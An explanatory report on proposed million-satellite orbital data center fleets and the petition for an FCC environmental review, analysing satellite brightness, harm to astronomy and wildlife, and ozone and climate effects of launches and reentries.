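- disposal orbits chosen to reduce reflections, pollution and collision risk;
- bonds or insurance to cover the cost of collisions;
- plans to capture old satellites and guide them down safely, with the money set aside in advance.

On astronomers' magnitude scale, higher numbers are fainter. The faintest stars most people can see in a dark sky are around magnitude 6, so a satellite that met the limit would normally be invisible to the naked eye, though not to telescopes. Faster removal and guided reentry would reduce the danger from debris but not the metal particles left in the upper atmosphere, because a satellite burns up either way. Of the measures on the list, staged licensing would do the most to limit harms that nobody can yet measure well, because the FCC could stop a fleet from growing before those harms became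 large.

The petitioners' staged licensing plan resembles SpaceX's own offer in March to start small and measure the effects, but it would require SpaceX to get the FCC's permission for each new batch of satellites. SpaceX wanted a license for all one million satellites from the start and promised to work with federal agencies on assessing the effects, according to Tech Newsday's *SpaceX proposes phased rollout for 1M-satellite data centre network* (2026).

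Because NEPA is procedural, it could not require the FCC to adopt these conditions. The petitioners therefore combined it with the public-interest test and a 2021 case, *Environmental Health Trust v. FCC*, in which the D.C. Circuit ruled against the FCC for failing to respond to evidence in its record. If a review showed that a condition would prevent serious harm at little cost, the FCC would find it hard to justify omitting that condition.

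### How the FCC and the companies reacted

The groups presented the petition as a demand for ordinary caution. DarkSky's director, Ruskin Hartley, said in Earthjustice's announcement that the projects "could permanently alter the night sky as we know it". PEER's director, Tim Whitehouse, called it "reckless" to allow a million orbiting data centers without a review. The word also appears in the headline of Gohd (2026), *'Reckless' space-based data centers lack environmental review, drawing criticism*.

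*Billionaires want data centers in space* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the FCC did not respond to a request for comment. In the separate license proceedings, SpaceX had already opposed any NEPA review, and Blue Origin had said in May that its application contained "multiple commitments" to protect astronomy and that it was exploring ways to make its satellites less visible.

FCC chairman Brendan Carr had shown interest in the industry before the petition. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), issued on March 26 with a proposal titled "Spectrum Abundance for Weird Space Stuff", he cited the SpaceX, Starcloud and Blue Origin plans as signs of how quickly the Space Bureau's work was changing.

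Carr's July 31 letters to the senior Republican and Democrat on the House science committee mattered more for the petition, though he did not mention it in them. The two lawmakers had written to him about Part 100, the new satellite licensing rules. He replied that the FCC's public-interest review under those rules would be based on four subjects: radio interference, efficient use of spectrum, foreign ownership and orbital debris.

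On that reading, the FCC could still consider faster removal from orbit and perhaps collision bonds, because both concern debris. It would have little basis for limiting the particles that satellites leave in the atmosphere or how bright the satellites are, even though its April decision favored efforts to limit light pollution.

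## Light from the satellites: astronomy, wildlife and people

People can see satellites because they reflect sunlight. They stand out most just after dusk and just before dawn, when the ground is dark but the Sun still shines a few hundred kilometers up. A million more satellites would reflect more light, but the amount depends on their design, which SpaceX had not finished when it applied.

### How bright one satellite looks

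A satellite looks brighter if it is larger, closer or more reflective. Its brightness also depends on the type of surface and the angle between the Sun, the satellite and the observer. A matte surface scatters light in every direction, while a smooth one, such as a solar panel, reflects it more like a mirror. People in the path of the reflection see a bright flash, or glint, and everyone else sees little.

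On the magnitude scale, where lower numbers are brighter, a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in light. Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026), in *Rings in the Sky*, estimated the magnitude of a data center satellite by treating it as a matte sphere:

V = −26.77 − 2.5 log₁₀[(2A/3π²)((π − φ) cos φ + sin φ)] + 5 log₁₀ R + 0.15X

V is the satellite's magnitude and −26.77 is the Sun's. A is the satellite's cross-section in square meters, multiplied by the fraction of light it reflects. φ is the angle at the satellite between the Sun and the observer, R is the distance in meters, and X is the amount of air the light passes through, which is 1 for a satellite straight overhead.

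For a Starmind satellite 1,000 km overhead at sunset, the calculation goes as follows:

- SpaceX gave an area of 800 square meters in its May letter, and Boley and colleagues assumed that 20 percent of the light is reflected, so A is 160.
- With the Sun on the horizon, φ is 90 degrees and the part of the formula containing φ equals 1. The whole logarithm term comes to −2.6.
- The distance adds 30, and the air adds 0.15.

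The result is magnitude 0.8, about as bright as the star Altair. The International Astronomical Union (IAU) recommends a limit of magnitude 7 at 550 km. The limit gets stricter with height, because a higher satellite crosses a telescope's image more slowly and leaves more light on each pixel. At 1,000 km the limit is 7.65, so this satellite would be about 550 times brighter than the limit.

A real satellite is mostly flat panels, so it can be much dimmer or much brighter than a sphere. If the solar panels in this example faced the Sun squarely, someone directly below would see them edge-on and get very little light from them. If the panels tilted slightly toward the ground, people in some places would see glints.

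### Why high satellites stay lit after dark

Directly above an observer, the Earth's shadow reaches a height of 6,378 × (1/cos θ − 1) km, where θ is the Sun's angle below the horizon. A satellite overhead at 550 km therefore enters the shadow when the Sun is 23 degrees below the horizon. At 1,000 km it stays lit until the Sun is 30 degrees below, and at 2,000 km until 40 degrees. Near the equator, where the Sun sinks about 15 degrees an hour, it reaches those angles about 1.5, 2 and 2.7 hours after sunset.

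At higher latitudes in summer, the Sun may never sink that far below the horizon. At 50 degrees north on the summer solstice, it is only about 17 degrees below at midnight, so any satellite passing overhead at more than about 280 km is lit all night.

The sun-synchronous satellites would form rings above the line between day and night. From middle latitudes, the rings would be highest at around 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. and would shift across the sky over the next two hours. In summer this would happen mostly in daylight, but in winter the sky is dark or nearly dark at those times. Inside the Arctic and Antarctic Circles, part of each ring would always be above the horizon, including throughout the polar night.

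These orbits also provide less sunlight than the companies suggest. Boley and colleagues calculated that only satellites above about 1,400 km would be in constant sunlight all year. Most of the proposed satellites would fly lower and, for part of the year, would pass through the Earth's shadow on each orbit.

### More satellites than stars

The American Astronomical Society (AAS), the main US organization of professional astronomers, gave the FCC preliminary simulations of a million-satellite fleet in March. The AAS compared the sky under this fleet with the sky under a large Starlink fleet, at three latitudes, at twilight and at midnight. DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility quote its conclusion that there would be "far more visible satellites than stars" over much of the globe, for much of the night and year. Even at the equinox,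 much of the sky would be free of very bright streaks for only about half of the dark hours. CleanTechnica (2026) published a simulation for 50 degrees north at midnight on the summer solstice, in which tens of thousands of SpaceX's data centers were visible to the naked eye.

These early results involved a lot of guesswork about the satellites. Sky & Telescope's *SpaceX Aims to Launch 1 Million AI Data Center Satellites* quoted the astronomer John Barentine, who expected them to be visible "probably all night long over much of the Earth" for much of the year, but noted that SpaceX had released too little detail to calculate their brightness.

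By August, Boley and colleagues had SpaceX's figure for the satellites' area. They modeled all 1,198,120 positions in SpaceX's May letter, about a fifth more than the number of satellites it had asked to launch. At 6 p.m. in winter at 30 degrees north, they counted 98,000 satellites brighter than magnitude 5, compared with about 500 stars. They counted 7,100 for Blue Origin's 51,600 satellites, assumed to be the same size, and 1,700 at 7 p.m. for Cowboy Space's 20,000. Even the smallest of these fleets could therefore outnumber the bright stars in the evening sky. Scientific American reported that the lights would be visible at dawn and dusk even from the most light-polluted cities.

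Barentine's "all night long" is accurate for high latitudes, and for middle latitudes in summer. At 30 degrees latitude, where many of the world's large telescopes are, most of the light would come in the first and last hours of the night. All these counts also assume that SpaceX fails to dim its satellites much.

### What telescopes on the ground would lose

The European Southern Observatory, which runs some of the world's largest telescopes in Chile, renewed its objections after the FCC approved Starmind, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Impact astronomy, pollute the atmosphere, risk major collisions* (2026). In *Large or bright satellite constellations*, the observatory's Olivier Hainaut (2026) calculated how many satellites would cross each part of the sky, how much of each image their trails would spoil, and, using a model developed for moonlight, how much of their light the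 air would scatter. Most of the results are for about an hour and a half after sunset, when the Sun is 21 degrees below the horizon.

Hainaut first assumed that all one million satellites met the magnitude 7 limit. An ordinary camera on a large telescope, taking five-minute exposures, would still record about four trails per image overhead and 11 or 12 lower in the sky toward the Sun. The trails would spoil between 6 and 16 percent of the image. By comparison, the observatory loses up to 3 percent of its observing time to equipment failures and about 10 percent to weather. Hainaut estimated that keeping losses below 3 percent would require keeping the total number of satellites worldwide under about 100,000, even if every one met the limit.

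The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, funded by the US government, is more sensitive to bright satellites. It began operating in 2025 and will photograph the southern sky repeatedly for ten years with a camera whose field of view is about seven times as wide as the Moon. A satellite bright enough to saturate the detector can leave ghost trails elsewhere in the image. Hainaut estimated Rubin's losses at 1 to 3 percent with satellites at magnitude 7. At magnitude 6, his estimate rose to 39 percent for the sky overhead, and the damage toward the Sun was more than enough to spoil every image.

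Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin*, published the most detailed estimates for Rubin in October. They simulated a year of the observatory's planned images, tracked 998,240 satellites through them, and calculated the brightness of each streak from the reflective properties of Starlink satellites. The three main studies make very different assumptions about the satellites:

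| Study | Satellites | Size or brightness | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boley and colleagues | 1,198,120 | 800 m², reflecting 20% of the light | None (matte sphere) |
| Hainaut | 1,000,000 | Magnitude 7, 6 or 5 at 550 km | None (brightness varies only with distance) |
| Jangid and colleagues | 998,240 | About 1,680 m² of solar panels, plus a radiator with 110 m² on each side | Panels tilted 20° from the Sun toward the Earth |

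Jangid and colleagues found that at least one sunlit satellite would cross about 20 percent of Rubin's images over the year, and more than 80 percent at the worst times. About 84 percent of the streaks would be brighter than magnitude 7. In twilight, when Rubin takes a quarter of its images, it would typically lose 5 to 10 percent of its pixels each night, and the worst image would lose 96 percent. But 82 percent of all images would lose no pixels. With a tenth of the satellites, the average twilight loss would fall only from 6.9 to 2.3 percent, because a few very bright streaks cause much of the loss.

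These losses are much smaller than Hainaut's for satellites of magnitude 6, mainly because the two studies use different measures of damage. Hainaut counted up to the whole image as lost when one satellite saturated the camera. Jangid and colleagues discarded a strip around each streak, and a whole detector chip (one of 189) only for satellites brighter than magnitude 2. They checked that rule against a few very bright streaks in real Rubin images, so their estimate is probably the better guide to lost pixels, but it leaves out fainter damage that could still distort measurements.

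The estimates of background light differ more. Hainaut found that scattered light from a million satellites at magnitude 7 would brighten the natural sky by only 0.1 to 0.2 percent, and by less than 1 percent at magnitude 5. Jangid and colleagues found an increase of more than 1,000 percent near twilight on moonless nights, fading to almost nothing in the middle of the night. Their satellites are much brighter, and they included times closer to sunset. They also added up the direct light of every visible satellite and spread it over the sky. A telescope as sensitive as Rubin would record each satellite as a separate streak, so only the light scattered by the air should brighten the gaps between streaks. In Hainaut's results, the scattered light was a tenth to a fifth of the direct light. At that ratio, a 1,000 percent increase becomes 100 to 200 percent, which would still make deep observations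 impossible at those hours.

Jangid and colleagues tilted the satellites' solar panels toward the Earth, which they describe as common practice, but this sends more glints to the ground. SpaceX could tilt them away from the Earth instead. A 20-degree tilt reduces a panel's power by only about 6 percent.

Their panels alone have about 2.1 times the area that SpaceX gave in May for the whole satellite, which was 800 square meters. That may turn out to be realistic, because Boley and colleagues note that SpaceX told the FCC in September that its satellites could reach 1,500 square meters. Some papers assume much larger designs. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) considers data centers with solar arrays 4 km across, which would look almost as large as the Moon and be visible in a blue sky. *The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites* (2026) considers a reflecting area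 of 16 square kilometers, enough for moonlight alone to make the satellites a problem all night. Neither result applies to Starmind, whose satellites would be thousands of times smaller in area.

To reduce the damage, astronomers could point Rubin east in the evening and west in the morning, away from most of the sunlit satellites, though this would change which parts of the sky it covers. Dodging individual satellites works only if there are no more than a few thousand bright ones. In a 2022 paper, Jinghan Alina Hu and colleagues simulated about 40,000 planned satellites and found that Rubin could halve the share of images with streaks if it spent 10 percent of its time avoiding them. The petitioners misread this paper when they cite it to say that Rubin could lose 10 percent of its observing time to today's Starlink and OneWeb satellites alone.

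The AAS also told the FCC that the data centers would "blind us to incoming hazardous asteroids". The pixel losses that Jangid and colleagues predict don't support so strong a claim. The concern is still reasonable, because astronomers search at twilight for asteroids that appear near the Sun, and Rubin usually needs six separate observations to confirm a new one. A brighter twilight sky could hide the faint ones.

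### Telescopes in space

Satellite trails also affect telescopes in low Earth orbit, because many satellites fly above them. In *Satellite Megaconstellations Will Threaten Space-Based Astronomy* (*Nature*, 2025), Alejandro Borlaff and colleagues simulated the effect of about 560,000 satellites. They found that trails would contaminate about a third of the Hubble Space Telescope's images and more than 96 percent of those from NASA's SPHEREx, Europe's planned ARRAKIHS and China's planned Xuntian.

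The petitioners have the Hubble figure right but give "as much as 92 percent" for the other telescopes. They seem to have confused the percentage with the average number of trails that the paper predicts in each Xuntian image, which is 92. The mistake slightly understates their case. The simulation also covered only about half as many satellites as the four companies proposed.

Boley and colleagues warn that dimming the satellites for people on the ground could make things worse for telescopes in orbit. A mirror-like coating, for example, reflects sunlight away from the Earth and out into space.

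### Stray radio signals and heat

Radio telescopes pick up satellites day and night. Deliberate transmissions are the smaller concern, because SpaceX plans to use radio only as a backup. SpaceX told the FCC that interference would therefore not grow with the size of the fleet, and that filters would suppress signals outside the intended frequencies. It also cited its agreement with the National Science Foundation (NSF), under which Starlink satellites avoid beaming at major radio telescopes.

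That reply leaves out the radio waves that leak from any computer or power system. Astronomers have measured such leaks from Starlink satellites with LOFAR, a radio telescope centered in the Netherlands. In 2023, Federico Di Vruno and colleagues detected them from 47 of the 68 satellites they observed, at frequencies between 110 and 188 MHz, far below those Starlink uses for its internet service. The following year, Cees Bassa and colleagues found that the leaks from second-generation satellites were up to 32 times stronger.

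Nobody has measured the radio leaks from a Starmind satellite. It would contain far more computing equipment than a Starlink, and so more potential sources of leaks, but good shielding could block most of them. The petitioners fear that a million such satellites would "blind" radio telescopes across dozens of protected bands. The LOFAR results justify testing for this before launch, but they can't be used to predict how strong the signals from a different satellite would be.

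The satellites' heat could also interfere with astronomy. A radiator at 77°C emits most strongly at an infrared wavelength of about 8 micrometers, close to a range that astronomers observe from the ground. It would keep emitting in the Earth's shadow, so it would still affect infrared telescopes at midnight. SpaceX acknowledged that these telescopes could detect the heat and that no widely accepted limits exist, and proposed developing some with the NSF. None of the three main studies modeled the effect.

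### Wildlife and human health

The petitioners say that artificial light at night can suppress the hormone melatonin and disturb people's sleep, and they quote a UN report that found "strong evidence" that long-term exposure raises the risk of cancer, diabetes, obesity and heart disease. They also say that a third of vertebrates and most invertebrates are nocturnal, and that artificial light disorients migrating birds, keeps bats from feeding and contributes to the decline of insects. One experiment they cite found up to 43 percent lower plant diversity in artificially lit grassland.

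Most of this research is about lamps, so the first thing to compare is the amount of light falling on a surface, which is measured in lux. The table gives rough values for the brightest part of a winter evening at about 30 degrees latitude, with three estimates for SpaceX's fleet.

| Source of light | Lux |
|---|---|
| Under a street lamp | About 10 |
| Full Moon | 0.3 |
| Fleet as bright as Boley and colleagues predict | About 0.05 |
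| Fleet as bright as Jangid and colleagues predict | About 0.005 |
| Natural sky without the Moon | 0.0005 |
| Fleet with every satellite at magnitude 7 | About 0.0004 |

The 0.05 comes from adding up the light of all the satellites that Boley and colleagues counted in each magnitude range. The ranges are wide, so the total could be off by a factor of two or three. The 0.005 is ten times the value for the natural sky, in line with the increase that Jangid and colleagues found.

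Even the highest estimate of the fleet's light is about 1/200 of the light under a street lamp, so the health claims look weak. At middle latitudes, the satellites would also be brightest at around 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., when many people have much stronger lamps on indoors. The 43 percent drop in plant diversity can't be applied to satellites without evidence that much weaker light has the same effect.

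The argument about harm to wildlife is stronger, but only if the satellites are bright. At 0.05 lux, the fleet would give about a sixth of the light of a full Moon, and many nocturnal animals change when they feed or hide according to the moonlight. The satellites would add this light every clear winter evening, even in the weeks when the Moon gives little, and it would reach wilderness and open sea where there are no lamps. In the polar winter it could last all day and night. The petitioners also cite evidence that even slight light pollution can harm the endangered little brown bat.

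Thousands of moving lights might confuse birds that navigate by the pattern of the stars, even if the total light were small. The same might be true of insects that use the sky to find their way. These hypotheses are reasonable, but studies of street lamps cannot settle them. Researchers would need to test animals under a realistic sky with moving lights.

SpaceX told the FCC in one sentence that its measures to dim the satellites would resolve concerns about sleep and wildlife. That would probably be true for most species if every satellite were dimmed to magnitude 7, because the whole fleet would then add less light than the natural moonless sky provides.

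### Navigation by the stars and dark-sky tourism

Traditional navigators in Hawaii and elsewhere in the Pacific steer without instruments, using a "star compass", a memorized set of points on the horizon where particular stars rise and set. They have to recognize individual stars low in the sky, but the total amount of light matters little to them.

The counts by Boley and colleagues suggest how hard that could become. At 6 p.m. on a winter evening at 30 degrees north, about 19,000 satellites brighter than magnitude 5 would be within 10 degrees of the horizon, compared with about 30 stars that bright. Hawaii is somewhat farther south, directly beneath SpaceX's lower-tilt orbits. Navigators could still see the stars in the middle of the night, when most of the satellites would be in shadow, and satellites of magnitude 7 would be too faint to bother them. Of the harms to people that the petitioners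 describe, this has the clearest mechanism.

The petitioners also worry about towns near national parks that earn money from stargazers. They cite a survey in which almost half of visitors said they might come less often if the night sky got worse, and a projection that dark-sky tourism on the Colorado Plateau would bring in $5.8 billion in visitor spending and support more than 10,000 jobs a year through the 2020s. The projection covers all dark-sky tourism in the region, and the satellites might take away only a small part of it. People do not always do what they say in surveys, and visitors could not find a better sky at another park because the satellites would be visible almost everywhere. But some might give up stargazing trips altogether, and the parks could do nothing to restore the view.

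### The companies' promises and Starlink's record

Nearly all of these harms depend on how far the companies can dim their satellites. In their applications, the companies made only general promises to do so. Cowboy Space gave the subject two sentences, Blue Origin gave it three, and Starcloud and SpaceX mentioned it only in passing. The American Astronomical Society (2026) asked the FCC to reject both SpaceX's and Blue Origin's applications.

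SpaceX gave more detail in its March reply, setting a goal of magnitude 7 and calling brightness a "core design criterion". It was testing ways to shade the satellites' bodies, radiators and solar panels or turn them away from the Earth, and developing computer models to predict how bright the satellites would look. But it argued that the FCC had no authority to regulate brightness, although the FCC had already put conditions on reflections in an earlier license for SpaceX's Starlink satellites.

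SpaceX has dimmed its satellites before. After complaints about the first Starlinks in 2019, it worked with astronomers, used less reflective materials and tilted the solar panels away from the Earth. According to *SpaceX plan for 1 million orbiting AI data centers could ruin astronomy*, newer Starlinks are only slightly brighter than the recommended limit. *Satellite Constellations Exceed the Limits of Acceptable Brightness Established by the IAU*, a 2025 paper by Anthony Mallama and Richard Cole, compared several companies' satellites with the IAU's limits and found them too bright. The large BlueBird satellites of the phone company AST SpaceMobile exceed the limits most. Hainaut used Mallama and Cole's measurements to estimate their brightness at about 36 times the limit.

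Starlink's record suggests the matte-sphere estimate is too pessimistic for SpaceX. For a satellite of 105 square meters, about the size of a current Starlink, the formula gives magnitude 1.7 at 550 km, roughly 100 times brighter than SpaceX has achieved. However, a Starmind satellite would have almost eight times that area. If SpaceX dimmed it as successfully as a Starlink that just met the limit, it would be about magnitude 6 at 1,000 km, four times as bright as the limit allows. Jangid and colleagues also found a typical brightness of about magnitude 6. To meet the limit, SpaceX would therefore have to dim its satellites considerably more effectively than it has so far, on a much larger design that also has to shed much more heat.

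The satellites would also have to stay dim reliably. Boley and colleagues estimate that about 7 percent of them would be moving to or from their working orbits at any time, when they may be harder to keep dim. In a fleet of a million, that is 70,000 satellites. About 1 percent of Starlink satellites have failed in orbit. At that rate, 10,000 Starmind satellites could end up tumbling and producing glints that nobody can control.

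In 2020, SpaceX set a brightness goal of magnitude 7 for Starlink. Boley and colleagues, citing that statement, write that some operators have since abandoned the target as unrealistic. No US agency has taken responsibility for holding operators to it. When the FCC approved Reflect Orbital's mirror satellite in July, Randolph (2026), in *U.S. approval of giant ‘space mirror’ satellite alarms astronomers*, reported that the decision left nobody responsible for regulating light pollution from satellites.

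## Rocket exhaust and burning satellites in the upper atmosphere

Even if SpaceX dims its satellites, launching them and letting them burn up on reentry would still pollute the upper atmosphere. Rocket launches and spacecraft reentries are about the only human activities that release pollution directly there, Aaron Boley, one of the astronomers who modeled the fleet's brightness, said in Space.com's *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit* (2026). The amounts have been small so far because there are few launches, with only about 330 to orbit worldwide in 2025. A million-satellite fleet would need thousands a year.

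The main worry is the ozone layer, which lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 km up, and absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. It has been recovering since countries agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out the chlorine-based chemicals that were destroying it. *Space Sustainability* (2026), a review of the research, warns that pollution from reentries could threaten that recovery. Particles in the stratosphere can also affect the climate by absorbing or reflecting sunlight.

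### Soot from launches

Most rockets burn carbon-based fuel and leave soot, also called black carbon. Near the ground, rain and wind clear soot from the air within weeks. The stratosphere has almost no rain, so rocket soot can stay there for up to three years, absorbing sunlight. *Impact of Rocket Launch and Space Debris Air Pollutant Emissions* (Ryan et al., 2022) estimated that rocket soot changes the Earth's energy balance about 500 times as much per kilogram as soot from aircraft and sources on the ground. Its effect on surface temperatures is less clear, because the soot heats the air around it but shades the ground below. EngineerIT's *Elon Musk is planning to build a solar data centre in space* cites research from 2022 and 2026 that leaves open whether the overall effect is warming or cooling.

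The petitioners rely on an early study by Martin Ross and colleagues, from 2010, which found that 1,000 launches a year for ten years would build up a layer of soot with about the same effect on the Earth's energy balance as all subsonic aircraft. SpaceX would need several times as many launches. But the study modeled small suborbital tourist rockets with a type of engine that makes a lot of soot, so its result doesn't carry over directly to SpaceX's Starship.

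Ryan and colleagues started from the 103 launches of 2019, which burned 32,000 tonnes of propellant. They found that ten years of steady growth in launches and reentries would reduce ozone by only about 0.01 percent worldwide, though by more over the Arctic in spring. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (2025) modeled much faster growth, to 2,040 launches a year, and found a loss of about 0.3 percent worldwide and 4 percent over Antarctica in spring. That loss comes from soot, which Starship produces, and from chlorine in the exhaust of solid-fuel rockets, which Starship does not use. The study left out the nitrogen oxides that form during reentry, so it covers only part of the damage from a large fleet.

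Starship burns methane, which makes less soot per tonne than the kerosene in SpaceX's current Falcon 9, but it burns far more fuel. Eloise Marais, an atmospheric chemist at University College London, told Space.com that a Starship launch would therefore probably make about as much soot as a launch of an existing rocket.

In November 2026 Marais and a colleague, Connor Barker, released estimates for SpaceX's full fleet. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Putting One Million SpaceX Data Centers in Space* that they calculated SpaceX would need at least 5,000 Starship launches a year, and that total launch emissions would rise to more than 150 times the 2025 level. Launches would rise only about 15-fold, but each Starship burns much more fuel than most of today's rockets. If Marais is right about soot per launch, soot would rise closer to 15-fold than 150-fold.

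Other estimates of the number of launches are higher. Space.com cites an Ars Technica calculation that SpaceX might need up to 77,000 launches to build the fleet, or about 15,300 a year, which would mean only 13 satellites per launch. A Starship that could carry 100 tonnes could lift 33 satellites of three tonnes each, the mass given in SpaceX's May letter to the FCC, but that many might be too bulky to fit.

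### How a satellite turns into dust

A reentering satellite hits the atmosphere at more than 7 km a second, compressing and heating the air in front of it. The hot air melts and vaporizes most of the spacecraft, mainly between 40 and 70 km up. According to Maloney, Portmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the atmospheric transport and possible radiative impact of alumina aerosols*, the aluminum vapor condenses at 60 to 70 km and turns into alumina (aluminum oxide). A kilogram of aluminum can make almost 1.9 kg of alumina because it combines with oxygen from the air. The tiny particles clump with one another and with meteor dust. In winter, sinking air over the poles carries them into the stratosphere.

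Alumina can help chlorine destroy ozone, though it does not destroy ozone directly. The stratosphere still contains a lot of chlorine from chemicals that countries have phased out, most of it in compounds that do not destroy ozone. On the surface of an alumina particle, these compounds can react with each other and release chlorine gas, which sunlight splits into single atoms. A chlorine atom breaks up an ozone molecule and, after another reaction, can break up the next. The reactions do not use up the alumina, which is a catalyst, so one particle can keep releasing chlorine for as long as it stays aloft.

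The heat of reentry also damages ozone, whatever the satellite is made of, because it makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* cites an estimate that reentries produced about 95 percent of the nitrogen oxides from spaceflight in 2019. Marais and Barker found that SpaceX's fleet could raise the amount from reentries by up to 150 times. They had to base some of their figures on NASA's Space Shuttle, and the amount from Starship's returning booster is still unclear.

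Aluminum is the most common of the metals involved, but copper, nickel and chromium can also speed up chemical reactions. *Space Sustainability* notes that researchers have hardly studied how these three behave in the cold, dry stratosphere. The same review notes that designing satellites to burn up completely means fewer pieces reach the ground, but more of the metal stays in the air.

### What researchers have measured

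In February and March 2023, a NASA research plane flew from Fairbanks, Alaska, at heights of up to 19 km. An instrument on board vaporized more than 500,000 airborne particles, one at a time, with a laser and identified their elements. *Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles* (Murphy, Abou-Ghanem and colleagues, 2023) estimates from these and earlier flights that about 10 percent of the larger sulfuric acid particles in the stratosphere contained metals from spacecraft, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points either way.

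The metals very likely came from rockets and spacecraft. Some particles contained niobium and hafnium in the same ratio as an alloy used in rocket nozzles. Others had far more aluminum than meteor dust does, without the extra sodium that a natural source would probably have added. Murphy and colleagues cite estimates that, before anyone applied to launch an orbital data center, about 210 tonnes of aluminum a year were already burning off spacecraft, compared with about 20 tonnes from meteors.

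Murphy and colleagues listed ways the metals might do harm, but did not find that they were doing any. For example, the metals might help ice form in the polar clouds where much of the ozone loss begins, or split the stratosphere's acid among more and smaller particles, which would reflect sunlight differently. They thought direct effects at ground level were unlikely. Reentries released less than two tonnes of lead a year, for example, compared with more than 700 from sources in the United States alone. Copper was a possible exception, because future reentries might double the amount in Antarctic snow.

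Researchers have also linked pollution to a particular rocket's reentry. On February 19, 2025, the upper stage of a Falcon 9 made an uncontrolled reentry over Europe. About 20 hours later, Robin Wing and colleagues used a laser instrument in northern Germany to detect about ten times the usual amount of lithium at a height of 96 km. They traced the air back to the rocket's path, but the measurement does not show that the lithium affected anything. *Optical and Radar Observations of the February 2025 Falcon 9 Upper-Stage Re-entry* (2026) probably describes the same reentry.

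These measurements are already somewhat out of date. Aviation Week's *Effect Of Spacecraft On Ozone Layer And Climate Worries Researchers* reported in November 2026 that more satellites now burn up each year than in 2023. *Tracking Rocket Launch and Spacecraft Re-entry Emissions Across the Space Age* (Barker and Marais, 2026) found that launches and the mass of reentering spacecraft both set records in 2025.

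### What the models predict

In the main model of a much larger load, Christopher Maloney and colleagues assumed that reentries would release 10,000 tonnes of alumina a year, which they considered consistent with about 60,000 satellites in orbit by 2040. NOAA's *Within 15 years, plummeting satellites could release enough aluminum to alter winds* (2025), a summary from the US agency where Maloney works, says that a satellite would then burn up every one to two days. That must be a mistake, because if 60,000 satellites last five years each, 12,000 come down every year, or about 33 a day.

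In the model, between 20,000 and 40,000 tonnes of alumina built up in the stratosphere, which implies that a typical particle stayed there for two to four years. Temperatures high above the Antarctic changed by about 1.5°C. The polar vortex, a ring of strong winds that traps very cold air over the pole in winter, slowed by about 10 percent in the Southern Hemisphere. Ozone loss depends on that cold, so the ozone hole weakened.

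The petitioners cite Maloney and colleagues as evidence of temperature changes but leave out the weaker ozone hole, a result that is inconvenient for them. That result is not good evidence that reentries would help the ozone layer, though, because the model did not include the chemistry by which alumina releases chlorine. Maloney called the study a "baby step" and hoped to repeat it with chemistry. Until someone does, nobody can say which effect would be larger.

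The effect on the climate is just as uncertain. In *Sensitivity analysis of radiative effects of alumina particles from spacecraft re-entries* (2026), Bernlochner, Nützel and colleagues examined two particle sizes from Maloney's scenarios. Particles with a radius of about 10 nanometers generally warmed the climate, and particles ten times larger usually cooled it. Both results were the opposite of Maloney's best estimates but within his range of uncertainty. Because researchers have also considered spreading alumina on purpose to cool the planet, Boley and Michael Byers called the pollution from reentering satellites "an uncontrolled experiment" in *Satellite mega-constellations create risks in Low Earth Orbit* (2021).

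The delay before any damage appears is also in dispute. José Ferreira and colleagues simulated burning aluminum atom by atom in *Potential Ozone Depletion From Satellite Demise During Atmospheric Reentry* (2024). Based on the size of the particles, they estimated that the particles might take up to 30 years to drift down to the ozone layer, according to *Satellite “megaconstellations” may jeopardize recovery of ozone hole*, a press release from the journal's publisher, AGU. In a model that Murphy and colleagues used, winds carried the particles down within months. The aircraft data support the faster estimate. They show more lithium relative to aluminum in 2022 and 2023 than in earlier years, probably because of newer alloys and batteries. This change could not have appeared so soon if the metal took decades to arrive.

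The Space Review objects that the predictions of harm come mostly from models, and that the strongest effects anyone has observed were local. In one often-cited case, a solid-fuel Titan rocket destroyed more than 40 percent of the ozone inside its exhaust plume within about 13 minutes. Both points are fair, but researchers cannot observe the global effects of a fleet 70 times larger than today's before it exists, so they have to rely on models to predict them.

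The petitioners suggest that metal from reentering satellites could affect the Earth's magnetic field and so disorient migrating birds, though they admit that this is speculative. The claim lacks even a good model to support it. The field comes mainly from molten iron in the Earth's core. Most of the metal from satellites probably turns into oxides, and alumina, the oxide of aluminum, does not conduct electricity. The bird study they cite is about electromagnetic noise from human technology, not changes in the Earth's own field.

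### How much alumina a million satellites would leave

Marais and Barker did not estimate the metal pollution from SpaceX's fleet, because SpaceX has not said what its satellites will contain. It is still possible to work out a rough range:

alumina per year = reentries × satellite mass × share of aluminum × share of the aluminum that becomes fine alumina × 1.89

Ferreira and colleagues assumed that a satellite is 30 percent aluminum. In their simulation, a 250 kg satellite left about 30 kg of fine alumina, or 0.12 tonnes per tonne of satellite, so only about 21 percent of its aluminum ended up in that form. Murphy and colleagues say that up to 90 percent of a satellite vaporizes. If all of the vaporized aluminum became alumina, each tonne of satellite would leave up to 0.51 tonnes.

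The table applies these two rates to several possible satellite masses. *A new space race*, an article by scientists republished by Creatives Unite, gives 800 kg for a current Starlink satellite and about 1,250 kg for a later version. The 5,000 kg figure comes from *Toward a mega megaconstellation of satellites*, which reports a plan to launch a million tonnes of satellites a year. The last row assumes that SpaceX brings down only the satellites that fly below 600 km, the only ones it has committed to burning up.

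| Satellite mass | Reentries a year | Total mass (tonnes a year) | Alumina (tonnes a year) | Multiple of Maloney's 10,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 200,000 | 160,000 | 19,000–82,000 | 2–8 |
| 1,250 kg | 200,000 | 250,000 | 30,000–130,000 | 3–13 |
| 3,000 kg | 200,000 | 600,000 | 72,000–310,000 | 7–31 |
| 5,000 kg | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 120,000–510,000 | 12–51 |
| 3,000 kg | 40,000 | 120,000 | 14,000–61,000 | 1.4–6 |

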